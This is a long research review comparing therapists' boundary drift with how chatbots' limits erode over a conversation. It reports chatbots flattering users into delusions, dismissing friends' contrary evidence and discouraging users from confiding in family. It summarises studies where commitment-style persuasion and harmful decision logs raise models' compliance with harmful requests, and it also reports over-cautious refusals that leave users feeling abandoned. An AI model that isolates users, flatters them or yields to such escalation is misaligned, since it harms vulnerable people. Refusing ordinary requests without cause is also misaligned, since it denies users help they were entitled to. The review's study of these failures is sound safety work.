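Therapists who drift towards serious violations often treat one patient as special, take on extra roles and stop consulting colleagues. Each of these behaviours has some counterpart in the chat logs.

Susan Rowan decided that her patient was an exception and relaxed her own rules. In the logs, it was mostly the users who acted on such a belief, after the chatbots told them that they or their ideas were exceptional. One user believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people who had been through such spirals and found that some had come to see themselves as a kind of saviour. One said, "I had a job I needed to be doing."

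Many users thought their chatbot was special too. Some invented rituals or coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation into the next. One user pasted the same text, which the chatbot had written to preserve its personality, into many new conversations. Starting a new chat clears the model's context, but a user can immediately restore the old relationship.

The model also labeled at least five messages to each of 17 users as claims that the chatbot understood or supported them as nobody else did, though raters confirmed only about two-thirds of such labels.

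Withdrawal from outside advice is harder to measure. One user showed the chatbot articles and comments from friends that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. The Raines similarly allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in them. But the check of the labels confirmed no examples of a chatbot dismissing evidence, so nobody can say how common this was. Morrin points out that withdrawal from people, like lost sleep, can do harm even when no single message looks unsafe.

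Losing touch with family and friends removes a check on the chatbot, much as Rowan's secrecy shut out her colleagues. It also leaves the user lonelier, which may make the chatbot more attractive.

So far, the resemblance is only in which behaviors appear. The clinical account is about their order, with first names and confidences coming well before sex. Moore and colleagues did not report whether flattery came before claims of sentience, or whether claims of a unique connection came before users withdrew from other people. They could find out by noting when each code first appears in each log.

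### How rare these cases are

Kroll objected to the clinical cases because nobody had counted the therapists who crossed boundaries and did no harm. That objection applies even more strongly to the chatbot logs, because Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users. They found sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages, but their definition includes restating what the user has said, which chatbots also do in healthy conversations. Of the messages with a known model, 81 per cent came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the rates can't be applied to current chatbots.

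Such spirals appear to be rare in ordinary use. Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, personal advice or companionship, and most of those are presumably harmless. But in surveys they also cite, 16 per cent of American adults had used AI for companionship at some point, and 24 per cent had used chatbots for mental health.

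In its October 2025 announcement on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who were already ill and whom the chatbot did not make worse. It could also miss people in a spiral whose messages look like fiction or amateur physics. Mehta and colleagues note that a very small share of so many users can still be hundreds of thousands of people.

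Moore and colleagues describe a review of psychiatrists' case notes in hospital records that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This count is also partial, because it could only include patients whose psychiatrist knew about the chatbot and recorded its use.

None of these figures comes from tracking the same users over time, so we can't use them to estimate how many people who begin with career advice or a screenplay end up like the users in the logs. Morrin proposes asking patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, linking these to health records. Developers could get a useful comparison sooner by taking a random sample of users with very long conversations and counting how many exchanged romantic messages without apparent harm.

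## Why might one concession make the next more likely?

In the invented biopsy case, the chatbot promised the user that she would be all right, and later agreed to be the only one she confided in. The promise may have made the second concession more likely. But the chatbot might have agreed to be her only confidant even if she had asked for that first. The history effect measures the difference. For a request *r* and an earlier conversation *h*, it is

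H(*r*, *h*) = P(comply | *r*, *h*) − P(comply | *r*)

If a chatbot agreed to be the sole confidant in 30 per cent of runs after the biopsy conversation and in 10 per cent of runs without it, the history effect would be 30 − 10 = +20 percentage points.

A positive history effect doesn't show that the promise was responsible, because the conversation also contained the user's fear and a good deal of other text. To isolate the promise, a researcher could write two versions of the conversation, one in which the chatbot promises and one in which it gently declines, and make the same request after each. Subtracting one history effect from the other cancels the cold rate and leaves

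P(comply | *r*, promise) − P(comply | *r*, no promise)

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a chatbot's limits might weaken during a conversation. The model may stay consistent with its earlier replies or slip out of its assistant character. Its early instructions may also lose influence as the text grows, or its training may have rewarded it for agreeing with people.

### Staying consistent with earlier replies

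People who have agreed to a small favour are often more willing to agree to a bigger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether this and six other principles of persuasion work on language models. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. The user always asked for help making one of six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, prompts that used the seven principles raised average compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent.

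Of the persuasion principles that Meincke and colleagues tested, commitment, which underlies the foot-in-the-door effect, raised the model's compliance the most. Compliance rose from 47 to 83 per cent when the model had already answered an easier request of the same kind. In the example they give, the comparison conversations opened with the same request, so the 36-point rise is an effect of the earlier exchange. They warn against ranking the principles, however, because each result depends on how they worded the prompt.

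According to Jordan's door-in-the-face study, Meincke and colleagues scripted the models' compliance with the easier request. This strengthens the evidence because, if the models had chosen whether to comply, only the more lenient runs would have included a concession before the harder request.

The earlier answer also put related technical material into the context, which might have made the next request look routine. However, in the test of another principle, reciprocity, the user supplied the related material instead of the model, and compliance was only 24 per cent in one version and 31 per cent in the other. The prompts differed in other ways too, but the low compliance counts against this explanation and suggests that it matters who wrote the material.

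Newer models seem harder to persuade. *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), the same team's older study of GPT-4o mini, found a rise of about 39 points across the seven principles, compared with 16 in the newer study, though some of the older study's requests were milder. Research on multi-turn attacks has also found that gradual escalation raises compliance with harmful requests.

An earlier answer can also make a model stricter. Jordan asked nine models each of the sixty opinion questions in four ways: on its own, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, after a more extreme version that the model was meant to refuse, and after an extreme question on an unrelated topic. The table gives the compliance rates for the first three. The last column shows the history effect of the refused extreme version.

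| Model | Cold | After a harmless question | After a refused extreme version | History effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
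| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance by 17.8 points on average, so the choice of baseline greatly affects how the results are interpreted. Haiku 4.5 granted 13.8 per cent of requests after refusing the extreme version. This looks like a concession compared with the 0.3 per cent it granted after a harmless question, but it was stricter than when asked cold, when it granted 29.8 per cent.

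Both studies tested the same version of GPT-5 mini. In the commitment test, an earlier answer raised the share of requests it didn't refuse by 33 points, whereas in Jordan's study an earlier answer lowered its compliance by 34.5 points. The studies used different requests and scored them differently, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The earlier answer in the commitment test was a smaller version of what the model was meant to refuse, while in Jordan's study it was only a neutral fact. Answering a question does not seem to make a model more likely to comply later unless the answer was itself a concession.

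A refusal can also make the next refusal more likely. After refusing an extreme question on an unrelated topic, five of the nine models became significantly less likely to answer the milder question, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 became more likely to answer it. But every model was more likely to answer the milder question after refusing its extreme version than after refusing an unrelated extreme question.

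Jordan suggests that a model follows the policy it stated when it refused. If it has refused to rank a class of institutions as a matter of objective fact, it can still offer a personal opinion without contradicting itself. If it has refused to write instructions for something, the same refusal covers a request for shorter instructions. This explanation fits a further test that used refused requests from public benchmarks. Most of these requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. When a model had first refused a larger version of the request, compliance did not rise significantly in any model, and in Opus 5 it fell by 13.3 points. But Jordan inferred the explanation from the models' replies, without examining their internal workings.

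Consistency can therefore help a chatbot keep a limit. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, found that models followed early instructions as well or better in longer conversations. Their earlier replies already followed those instructions, so the models had examples to copy. If the chatbot in the biopsy case had kindly declined to promise a good result, it might have been more likely to decline the next request too.

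### When a harmful record has little effect

If models simply copied their past behaviour, a record of harmful acts should lead to more harmful acts. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested this on 17 models with 100 short scenarios from fields such as healthcare and finance. Each scenario gave the model a log of three harmful decisions and asked it to choose the next action from two safe and two harmful options.

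When shown a log that included harmful decisions and given neutral instructions, the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) always chose a safe action. When the system prompt also told them to stay consistent with the log, they chose a harmful action in 91 to 98 per cent of scenarios. The instruction had little effect on its own, since no model chose a harmful action more than 8 per cent of the time when the log contained only safe decisions.

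Some models followed a record of harmful decisions sooner than others. With the consistency instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose harm every time after just one harmful decision in the log. GPT-5.5 chose harm in at most 3 per cent of scenarios after one, but in 76 per cent after two.

Some models continued the harmful course without being told to be consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 76 per cent of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48 per cent. Gemini's rate fell to 47 per cent when Rodríguez Salgado shuffled the options, so part of it came from their order. These rates do not isolate the effect of the history, because Rodríguez Salgado did not test safe logs with neutral instructions. But after a safe log, Gemini chose harm only 4 per cent of the time even when told to be consistent, so the harmful log probably explains most of the difference.

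A user can ask for consistency by reminding the chatbot of what it said before. The woman in the biopsy case might write that the chatbot promised to be there for her. Rodríguez Salgado did not test reminders from users. Their effect could be much weaker, because developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message. These reminders would still be worth testing, because people naturally remind each other of promises.

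Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a much longer record. Before each test question, Kaplan showed the small model Qwen3.5-9B 100 exchanges about medicine, written as if the model had given the answers itself. When all 100 answers were subtly harmful, the model still gave no harmful answers to the 194 new medical questions it answered. On questions about whether it would seek extra resources or power, its answers differed by less than one point from those it gave after 100 correct examples, and according to the statistical analysis, any real difference was no more than about 2.5 points.

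However, the model failed to answer 46 of the 240 medical questions because it ran out of space while reasoning, which never happened after correct examples. On 75 per cent of the other questions, its reasoning referred to being tested, compared with 39 per cent after correct examples. A real user's conversation might look less like a test.

Kaplan ran the test with harmful examples in the context only with reasoning on, which may also have hidden an effect. In a separate experiment, Kaplan gave the same model extra training on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. The model's answers looked normal with reasoning on, but with reasoning off it gave the desired answer on resources and power about 30 percentage points less often.

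One earlier concession had a large effect in Meincke and colleagues' commitment test, while 100 bad answers had none here. Reasoning can't fully explain the difference, because both studies had it switched on. A more likely explanation is what the user asked for next. An ordinary medical question has a good answer, so the model can satisfy the user without repeating its earlier mistakes. In the commitment test, the user asked for more of what the model had already given. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation remains a guess.

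### Slipping out of the assistant character

A chatbot's trained character may also change during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in three models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

They first had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They also collected answers from the model as its ordinary self. They averaged the activations at a middle layer for each set of answers, then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result, which they call the Assistant Axis, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Any later reply has a position along it, and a low position means the model's internal state resembles a played role more than the usual assistant.

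Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations towards the assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful replies to prompts that asked them to play a harmful character. When they pushed the other way, the models took on new identities more readily. Qwen 3 32B, for example, wrote that it was born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice led to positions far from the assistant end, while practical questions kept the models close to it.

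Another result counts against the idea that this is the start of a slow slide, though it looks like one. Lu and colleagues tried to predict the position of each reply from the user's latest message alone. The share of variation their predictions accounted for (R²) was 0.53 to 0.77 for the position, but only 0.10 for the change since the model's previous reply.

The model's position mostly matches what the user has just written. If each message nudged the model a little further from where it already was, we would expect the message to predict the change in position well, but it doesn't. A model that sounds mystical at turn twelve is probably responding to a mystical message, and a question about code should bring it most of the way back.

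The conversation's history could still have an effect. Lu and colleagues pooled all four kinds of conversation, so a message may predict the position partly because it shows whether the user wants help with code or with grief. They also point out that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. If the chatbot in the biopsy case answers fear with devotion, the user may write something more intimate, which draws an even more devoted reply. One concession would then lead to the next through the user's messages, without any lasting change in the model. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots also tended to answer romantic messages with romantic replies.

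A model far from the assistant end is more likely to give harmful answers, but it does not always do so. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played a role, followed each with 440 harmful questions, and checked how often it gave a harmful answer. Harmful answers tended to be more frequent when the first reply was further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation, and much also depends on which character the model has adopted. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

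Lu and colleagues tested three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are older and smaller than the models in today's leading chatbots. They also found that limiting how far the activations could move along the axis reduced harmful replies, which is further evidence that a model's position on the axis matters. But they did not test whether a concession changes that position.

### Fading instructions

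*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research from 2024 which found that models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and which suggested declining attention to those instructions as one cause. Real models spread their attention unevenly, but if a model spread it evenly over its context, a system prompt of 500 tokens (words or parts of words) would get half of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2.5 per cent in a context of 20,000.

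Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how fast the influence of an opening fades by giving small models two different openings followed by the same text. Any remaining difference in the models' internal states had to come from the opening. After *t* tokens, the difference was roughly proportional to *t*^−α, with α between 0.55 and 0.7 in the later layers of trained models. At that rate, ten times as much text leaves 20 to 28 per cent of the difference.

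When Xiang increased the models' attention to the opening, the fading stopped or reversed, which is good evidence that diluted attention was the cause. The evidence about behaviour is weaker. A mild version of the adjustment made models follow instructions better, but over several turns the improvement was only a trend. The texts were also short, around 2,000 tokens.

In a real conversation, the model's own replies can help maintain the effect of an instruction. If the system prompt asks for a formal tone and the first ten replies are formal, the eleventh can copy them. Each concession weakens this effect by adding an example of the opposite behavior. Earlier replies might therefore have more influence as the effect of the original instruction fades.

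*SEQUOR* (2026) tested how well models follow instructions over 50 turns. Models followed them less and less, even when the user gave just one instruction at the start. When users added or replaced instructions, performance fell by an average of 27 per cent from the first turn to the last. These results show a decline but not its cause.

In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B began to exceed a word limit as conflicting style requests built up, and returned to the limit as soon as the researchers restated it. GPT-4.1 kept to the limit throughout. The recovery fits the fading explanation, but a reminder is also the most recent message, so it could help regardless of what caused the lapse.

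Diluted attention can't be the only cause. *DIAL* (2026) describes a trained add-on that controls how strongly a model shows a chosen quality. The add-on acts on every token the model writes, so it doesn't depend on the model's attention to early text. Even so, over turns 2 to 10, the model scored 0.65 lower on average than on the same requests asked alone. Since the requests were the same, this is a history effect, measured as a score instead of a compliance rate.

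The researchers then added one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests. The version trained this way scored between 1.33 and 1.49 over the ten turns, whereas the original had fallen to 0.75 by turn 10. So part of the decline probably came from training on conversations that were too short.

Safeguards that a model learned in training are not in the context, so they can't fade as a system prompt can, but length may still affect them. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools, followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random text that contained no concessions or persuasion. As the text grew, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent. GPT-5 refused often at every length. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80 per cent and fell to about 10 per cent according to the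 abstract, or by half according to the results section.

Grok 4 Fast refused less often with 200,000 tokens of added text, but this did not make it more harmful, because it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. Most chats contain far less text, and random tokens are a poor substitute for conversation. Still, the experiment shows that length alone can make refusals more or less frequent.

### Training that rewards agreement

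Sycophancy could explain why a chatbot makes the first concession. During preference training, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out mathematically how the second model can learn people's slight preference for replies that agree with them, and how further training can then magnify that bias. OpenAI described a related problem with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

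Preference training may not be the main cause, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. In two of them, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, most of the increase came before preference training, which then added 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3 and nothing in SmolLM3. The models were also fairly sycophantic on some tests before they were trained to be assistants, perhaps because people often agree with each other in the text they learned from. By contrast, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy. The effect may depend on the developer's data.

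A fixed tendency to agree would make every turn somewhat riskier, but it would not by itself cause gradual erosion. Sycophancy can cause erosion only if the conversation makes it stronger.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. They sent an average of 90 messages each, or about 34,000 tokens including the replies. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without a student's history in the context. A judge model checked whether each reply acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking.

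The models usually agreed more often when they were given a student's earlier conversation or a short profile of the student, similar to the memory that some chatbots keep of their users. The conversation raised Llama 4 Scout's rate of agreement by 25 per cent. For three other models, the profile produced the largest increase: 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

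Consistency with earlier replies doesn't easily explain the effect of the profiles, because a profile describes the user and doesn't include those replies. Models may agree more when they have more information about the user. But Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro also became more agreeable, by 15 and 9 per cent respectively, after artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so that information can't explain all of the increase in those two models.

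Jain and colleagues' experiment shows that context can increase sycophancy. But they did not vary how often the chatbot had already agreed with the student, so the experiment does not show that one agreement leads to another.

### Which causes the experiments support, and why models differ

Consistency has the most direct causal evidence, since Meincke and colleagues changed what the model had already agreed to and compliance rose sharply. However, a version in which the model declined the easier request would have been a better comparison than the cold request. The experiments on the other causes test only part of how one concession might lead to the next. Lu and colleagues showed that a model's position on the Assistant Axis affects its behaviour, but not that conceding shifts that position. Xiang showed that attention controls how long an opening matters inside small models, but did not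 show that this breaks safeguards in commercial chatbots. None of these researchers trained two versions of a model, one rewarded for agreement and one not, to test whether the first conceded more over a long conversation.

Models differ partly because their developers trained them differently. In Jordan's results, the split follows company and model family, not size. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro granted the opinion requests about equally often when there was no earlier conversation, but having just refused something affected them in opposite ways. The results from *DIAL* suggest that the share of long conversations in a model's training also matters. Developers rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to check either explanation.

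Following instructions well is usually a strength, but it can make a more capable model less steady. In Rodríguez Salgado's test, the instruction to stay consistent with a harmful log changed the choices of the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models more than those of any other model, but it had little effect on the same companies' smaller models.

The same model can also resist one kind of history and give way to another. Haiku 4.5 chose a harmful action in only 14 per cent of scenarios when told to stay consistent with a harmful log, and a harmless question almost stopped it from giving the opinions Jordan asked for. But all seven persuasion principles Meincke and colleagues tried, including commitment, made it more likely to help with a regulated drug.

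## How far do lessons from therapy carry over to chatbots?

Clinicians attribute drift to a therapist's loneliness, love or fear of a complaint. The causes researchers have proposed for chatbots, such as copying earlier replies or learning to agree with people, do not depend on such feelings. The comparison therefore rests on the situations of therapist and chatbot, which are similar in some ways and very different in others.

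### What the two situations share

Therapy and chatbot conversations both take place in private between two parties. Gabbard (2001), in *Boundaries, Culture, and Psychotherapy*, calls therapy a "radically private setting" and warns that without routine consultation this privacy can lead a therapist badly astray. Chatbot users, too, usually have no friend or colleague observing the conversation.

In both settings, one party is often distressed and keeps asking for more. In an example from *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026), which tests mental health support in a Chinese context, a user put emotional pressure on the model Qwen3-32B and bargained over confidentiality in a crisis. The model refused at first, then wavered, and eventually gave in.

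Therapists and chatbots can both be inclined to please. Some therapists can't bear a patient's anger after a refusal, and training can reward a chatbot for replies that people like.

Each step in gradual boundary erosion looks kind, even to the person taking it. Gabbard had evaluated or treated nearly 150 therapists who had violated boundaries, and he was struck by how convinced they were that they were acting for the patient's good. A chatbot's promise that a biopsy result will be fine looks kind too, so a reviewer who searched its replies for hostility would find nothing wrong.

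These similarities are a good reason to check chat logs for the warning signs that clinicians know, such as secrecy and special exceptions, but they don't show whether the same remedies would work.

### What the differences change

Much clinical advice depends on the therapist having desires and a career. *Treatment Boundaries* (Simon, 2001) relies on a "rule of abstinence", under which therapists must not seek personal gratification at the patient's expense. Gabbard tells therapists who find themselves hugging a patient or giving presents to question their own motives and consult a colleague. A chatbot has tendencies from its training, but it has no marital problems and no licence to lose, so the usual risk factors can't predict which chatbot's boundaries will erode. The developer, however, may profit when people keep talking. The rule of abstinence therefore applies best to the company,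 as does the clinical rule that the professional stays responsible however hard the patient pushes.

A therapist has one role, and stepping outside it is a warning sign, but a general chatbot routinely changes roles. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed users and clinicians about chatbots' refusals. One clinician pointed out that the same chatbot might be someone's romantic partner, doctor and financial adviser, and thought it dangerous for a user to expect all of that from it. But because general chatbots are meant to fill many roles, a change of role can't by itself count as drift.

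The standard also has to fit the role. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a case manager at a community mental health centre who took a patient to appointments and brought both their families to the beach, so that the patient could practise socialising and see how another parent behaved. When the case manager became pregnant and the relationship had to end, the patient complained. Nobody found evidence of exploitation or harm, but the board judged the case manager as if she were a psychoanalyst. Holding a storytelling app to a therapist's standard would be a similar mistake. But if a user starts talking about suicide, the app's role changes and it needs a stricter standard.

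Researchers can also rerun chatbot conversations to compare many chatbots under identical conditions. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) put 17 chatbots through 150 scripted conversations each. In each conversation, a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help in the same words. Researchers could also count how often chatbots cross boundaries harmlessly, the figure that Kroll wanted for therapists. The drawback is that users can restart conversations too. While a patient can't make a therapist forget a refusal, a chatbot user can open a new chat or try another company's product, as one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees did.

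A flaw in a chatbot affects everyone who uses it, whereas a therapist's bad habit affects only that therapist's clients. Nepal and colleagues tested old and new versions of five chatbots, and in all five the new version stopped recommending outside help sooner. OpenAI's two newer versions stopped after about half as many user refusals as the older ones. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users express suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that is about a million people a week, and a reply that harmed one in a hundred of them would harm about 10,000. A correction to the model also reaches all its users, which is an advantage over retraining therapists one at a time.

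Some users push a chatbot's limits on purpose, to test the system or to get something harmful out of it, and the clinical picture of a patient who asks for more out of need doesn't fit them. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees complained that safeguards seem designed for such people, though "most people who use the model aren't trying to prompt engineer it". But a chatbot has trouble telling manipulative users from those in need. A therapist who offers a patient a lift in a blizzard can see the snow, whereas a chatbot has only the user's word for their situation. If it relaxes a limit for users in real distress, it will also relax it for users who fake distress.

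### How practitioners judged chatbot counsellors

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply professional codes to chatbots. For 18 months, the researchers followed seven peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors wrote instructions for language models to act as CBT counsellors, tested the resulting chatbots on themselves in 110 sessions, and met weekly to discuss what went wrong.

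The researchers then took transcripts of 27 real sessions between clients and human peer counsellors. They gave a model the conversation up to one of the client's messages and had it write the next reply in the counsellor's place. Three licensed psychologists looked for ethical violations in the results. From the discussions and the reviews, Iftikhar and colleagues drew up 15 risks under five themes:

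| Theme | Risks |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Following a method rigidly; dismissing the client's lived experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Lecturing; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly suggesting that clients cause their own problems |
| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand or relate; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
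| Lack of safety and crisis management | Relying on users to spot errors; handling crises badly; not recognising its own limits; abandoning the client |

Only some of these faults are boundary problems in the clinical sense. Posing as a companion is one, but lecturing is just poor technique. Kroll makes the same distinction for therapists when he calls answering the phone during a session bad practice rather than a boundary crossing. The list also contains opposite faults. In one simulated session, a client said that her father wished she had never been born, and the chatbot reinforced the belief. In another, a client wrote of feeling lonely and depressed, and the chatbot said it couldn't help and suggested a professional or a trusted person, without naming any service. Making the chatbot more guarded to fix the first fault might make the second worse.

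A limit can be flexible for a therapist but much stricter for a chatbot, as the psychologists' view of self-disclosure shows. One said she might tell a patient who can't sleep that she has had sleepless nights herself, to make the experience feel normal. From a chatbot, this would be a lie. The psychologists also objected to chatbots using phrases such as "I understand", arguing that there is no self behind them. That objection is harder to accept, since people often say "I understand" as a courtesy.

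The study tested only old models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3, with no special training in counselling. The sessions came from a single CBT platform, and all three psychologists worked under the same country's ethical code. Iftikhar and colleagues did not count how often each risk occurred, so the list can't show whether chatbots do worse than human counsellors. It can't show drift either, because the clients' messages came from the original transcripts and did not change in response to what the chatbot wrote.

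Iftikhar and colleagues also point out that a therapist can lose a licence for such conduct, while chatbots did not fit any existing system of liability. The law has begun to change. According to Nepal and colleagues, California has required companion chatbots since January 2026 to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

### The case against strict rules in therapy

By 1998, Gutheil and Gabbard thought the profession had overreacted to boundary theory, including their own work. In *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings*, they describe a cartoon in which a patient holds out a hand to shake and the therapist sneers, "Nice try!" Their real cases show why banning touch would be wrong. In one, a patient arrived with the news that her son had died and reached out to embrace her therapist, who accepted. They write that refusing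 would very likely have devastated her.

A badly drafted rule can also do harm. A Minnesota regulation allowed discipline for any conduct that a patient might reasonably interpret as sexual. Gutheil and Gabbard feared that therapists would avoid the subject of sex altogether, and that patients would conclude that their sexuality was too shameful to discuss.

Kroll thinks the guidelines themselves are at fault, because they present the habits of one school of therapy as if the whole profession agreed on them. In one case he retells, a trainee analyst stayed so neutral that he could not respond when a patient was distressed about her seriously ill baby. The patient quit at the next session, telling him that he was sicker than she was. In another case, a snowstorm stranded a patient at her therapist's home office, and his children invited her to dinner. The therapist expected disaster, but she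 found his family and the meal ordinary, and gradually stopped pressing him for personal details.

Kroll also cites a study of trauma patients that is closely relevant to chatbots. The patients were much more distressed when therapists rejected their requests for touch or personal information without explanation than when therapists agreed within limits or explained their decision. Kroll admits that relying on patients' own reports is a weakness, but the reports suggest that how a therapist refuses matters as well as whether they refuse.

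Zur (2004), in *Do Boundaries In Therapy Protect Or Harm?*, argues that strict boundaries may make exploitation easier, because they isolate the patient with the therapist. In a small town, where therapist and patient also meet at church or in the shop, other people can see how they behave. A chatbot user is already isolated in the way that worries Zur, so it matters more that the chatbot encourages contact with other people. Zur still recommends firm structure for some patients, such as those who are acutely paranoid.

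The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kroll does not question the ban on sexual contact, and Zur says that exploitation is always unethical. Gabbard regards only two limits as fixed, no sex with patients and no financial dealings apart from the fee, and treats the rest as matters of judgement.

Kroll prefers broad principles such as "do no harm". Gabbard answers that the therapists he saw believed they were doing good, so a principle that relied on their judgement would not have stopped them. This is the best argument for having at least some fixed limits. Simon goes further and claims that many more therapists have done harm by ignoring the guidelines than by applying them too rigidly. He gives no figures, and Kroll concedes that his own cases are only anecdotes.

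### Harm from over-cautious chatbots

Chatbots can also be too strict. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States and interviewed 16 of them. One user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though a couple had not when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor, and he felt that it was no longer on his side. Another user felt shame when a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate. Gutheil and Gabbard feared that patients would feel similar shame if therapists avoided talking about sex.

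One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject, but later decided that it "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". The clinicians generally favoured referring people to human help, although one said that giving only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, professionals rated refusals 4.07 on average and users 3.64, both close to the midpoint. Tang and colleagues took most of their examples from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so these ratings probably make refusals look worse than they usually are.

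Ni and Yang call this kind of injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and compare it to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which counts as abandonment under professional ethics. They propose that a chatbot should acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the limit and offer a choice of next steps. They present this proposal in a viewpoint article, as a hypothesis for others to test.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) raises a different objection. Some therapy works by having clients stay with distressing memories or challenge their own thinking, but a model trained to be safe and helpful tends to protect them from the distress. The same failures appeared in two quite different kinds of therapy. The objection matters a great deal for a chatbot that delivers treatment, but less for a general one, where no therapist supervises the exercise.

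Nepal and colleagues' experiment shows that a chatbot can be cautious in one way and lax in another. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help when the user first mentioned suicidal thoughts. After the user declined, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 of the 10 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so through an average of 0.01. The table covers four of the chatbots. Its first three columns give shares of their replies after a refusal, and the last gives the share of conversations in which the chatbot suggested help again after the user changed the subject.

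| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way | Suggested help again later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

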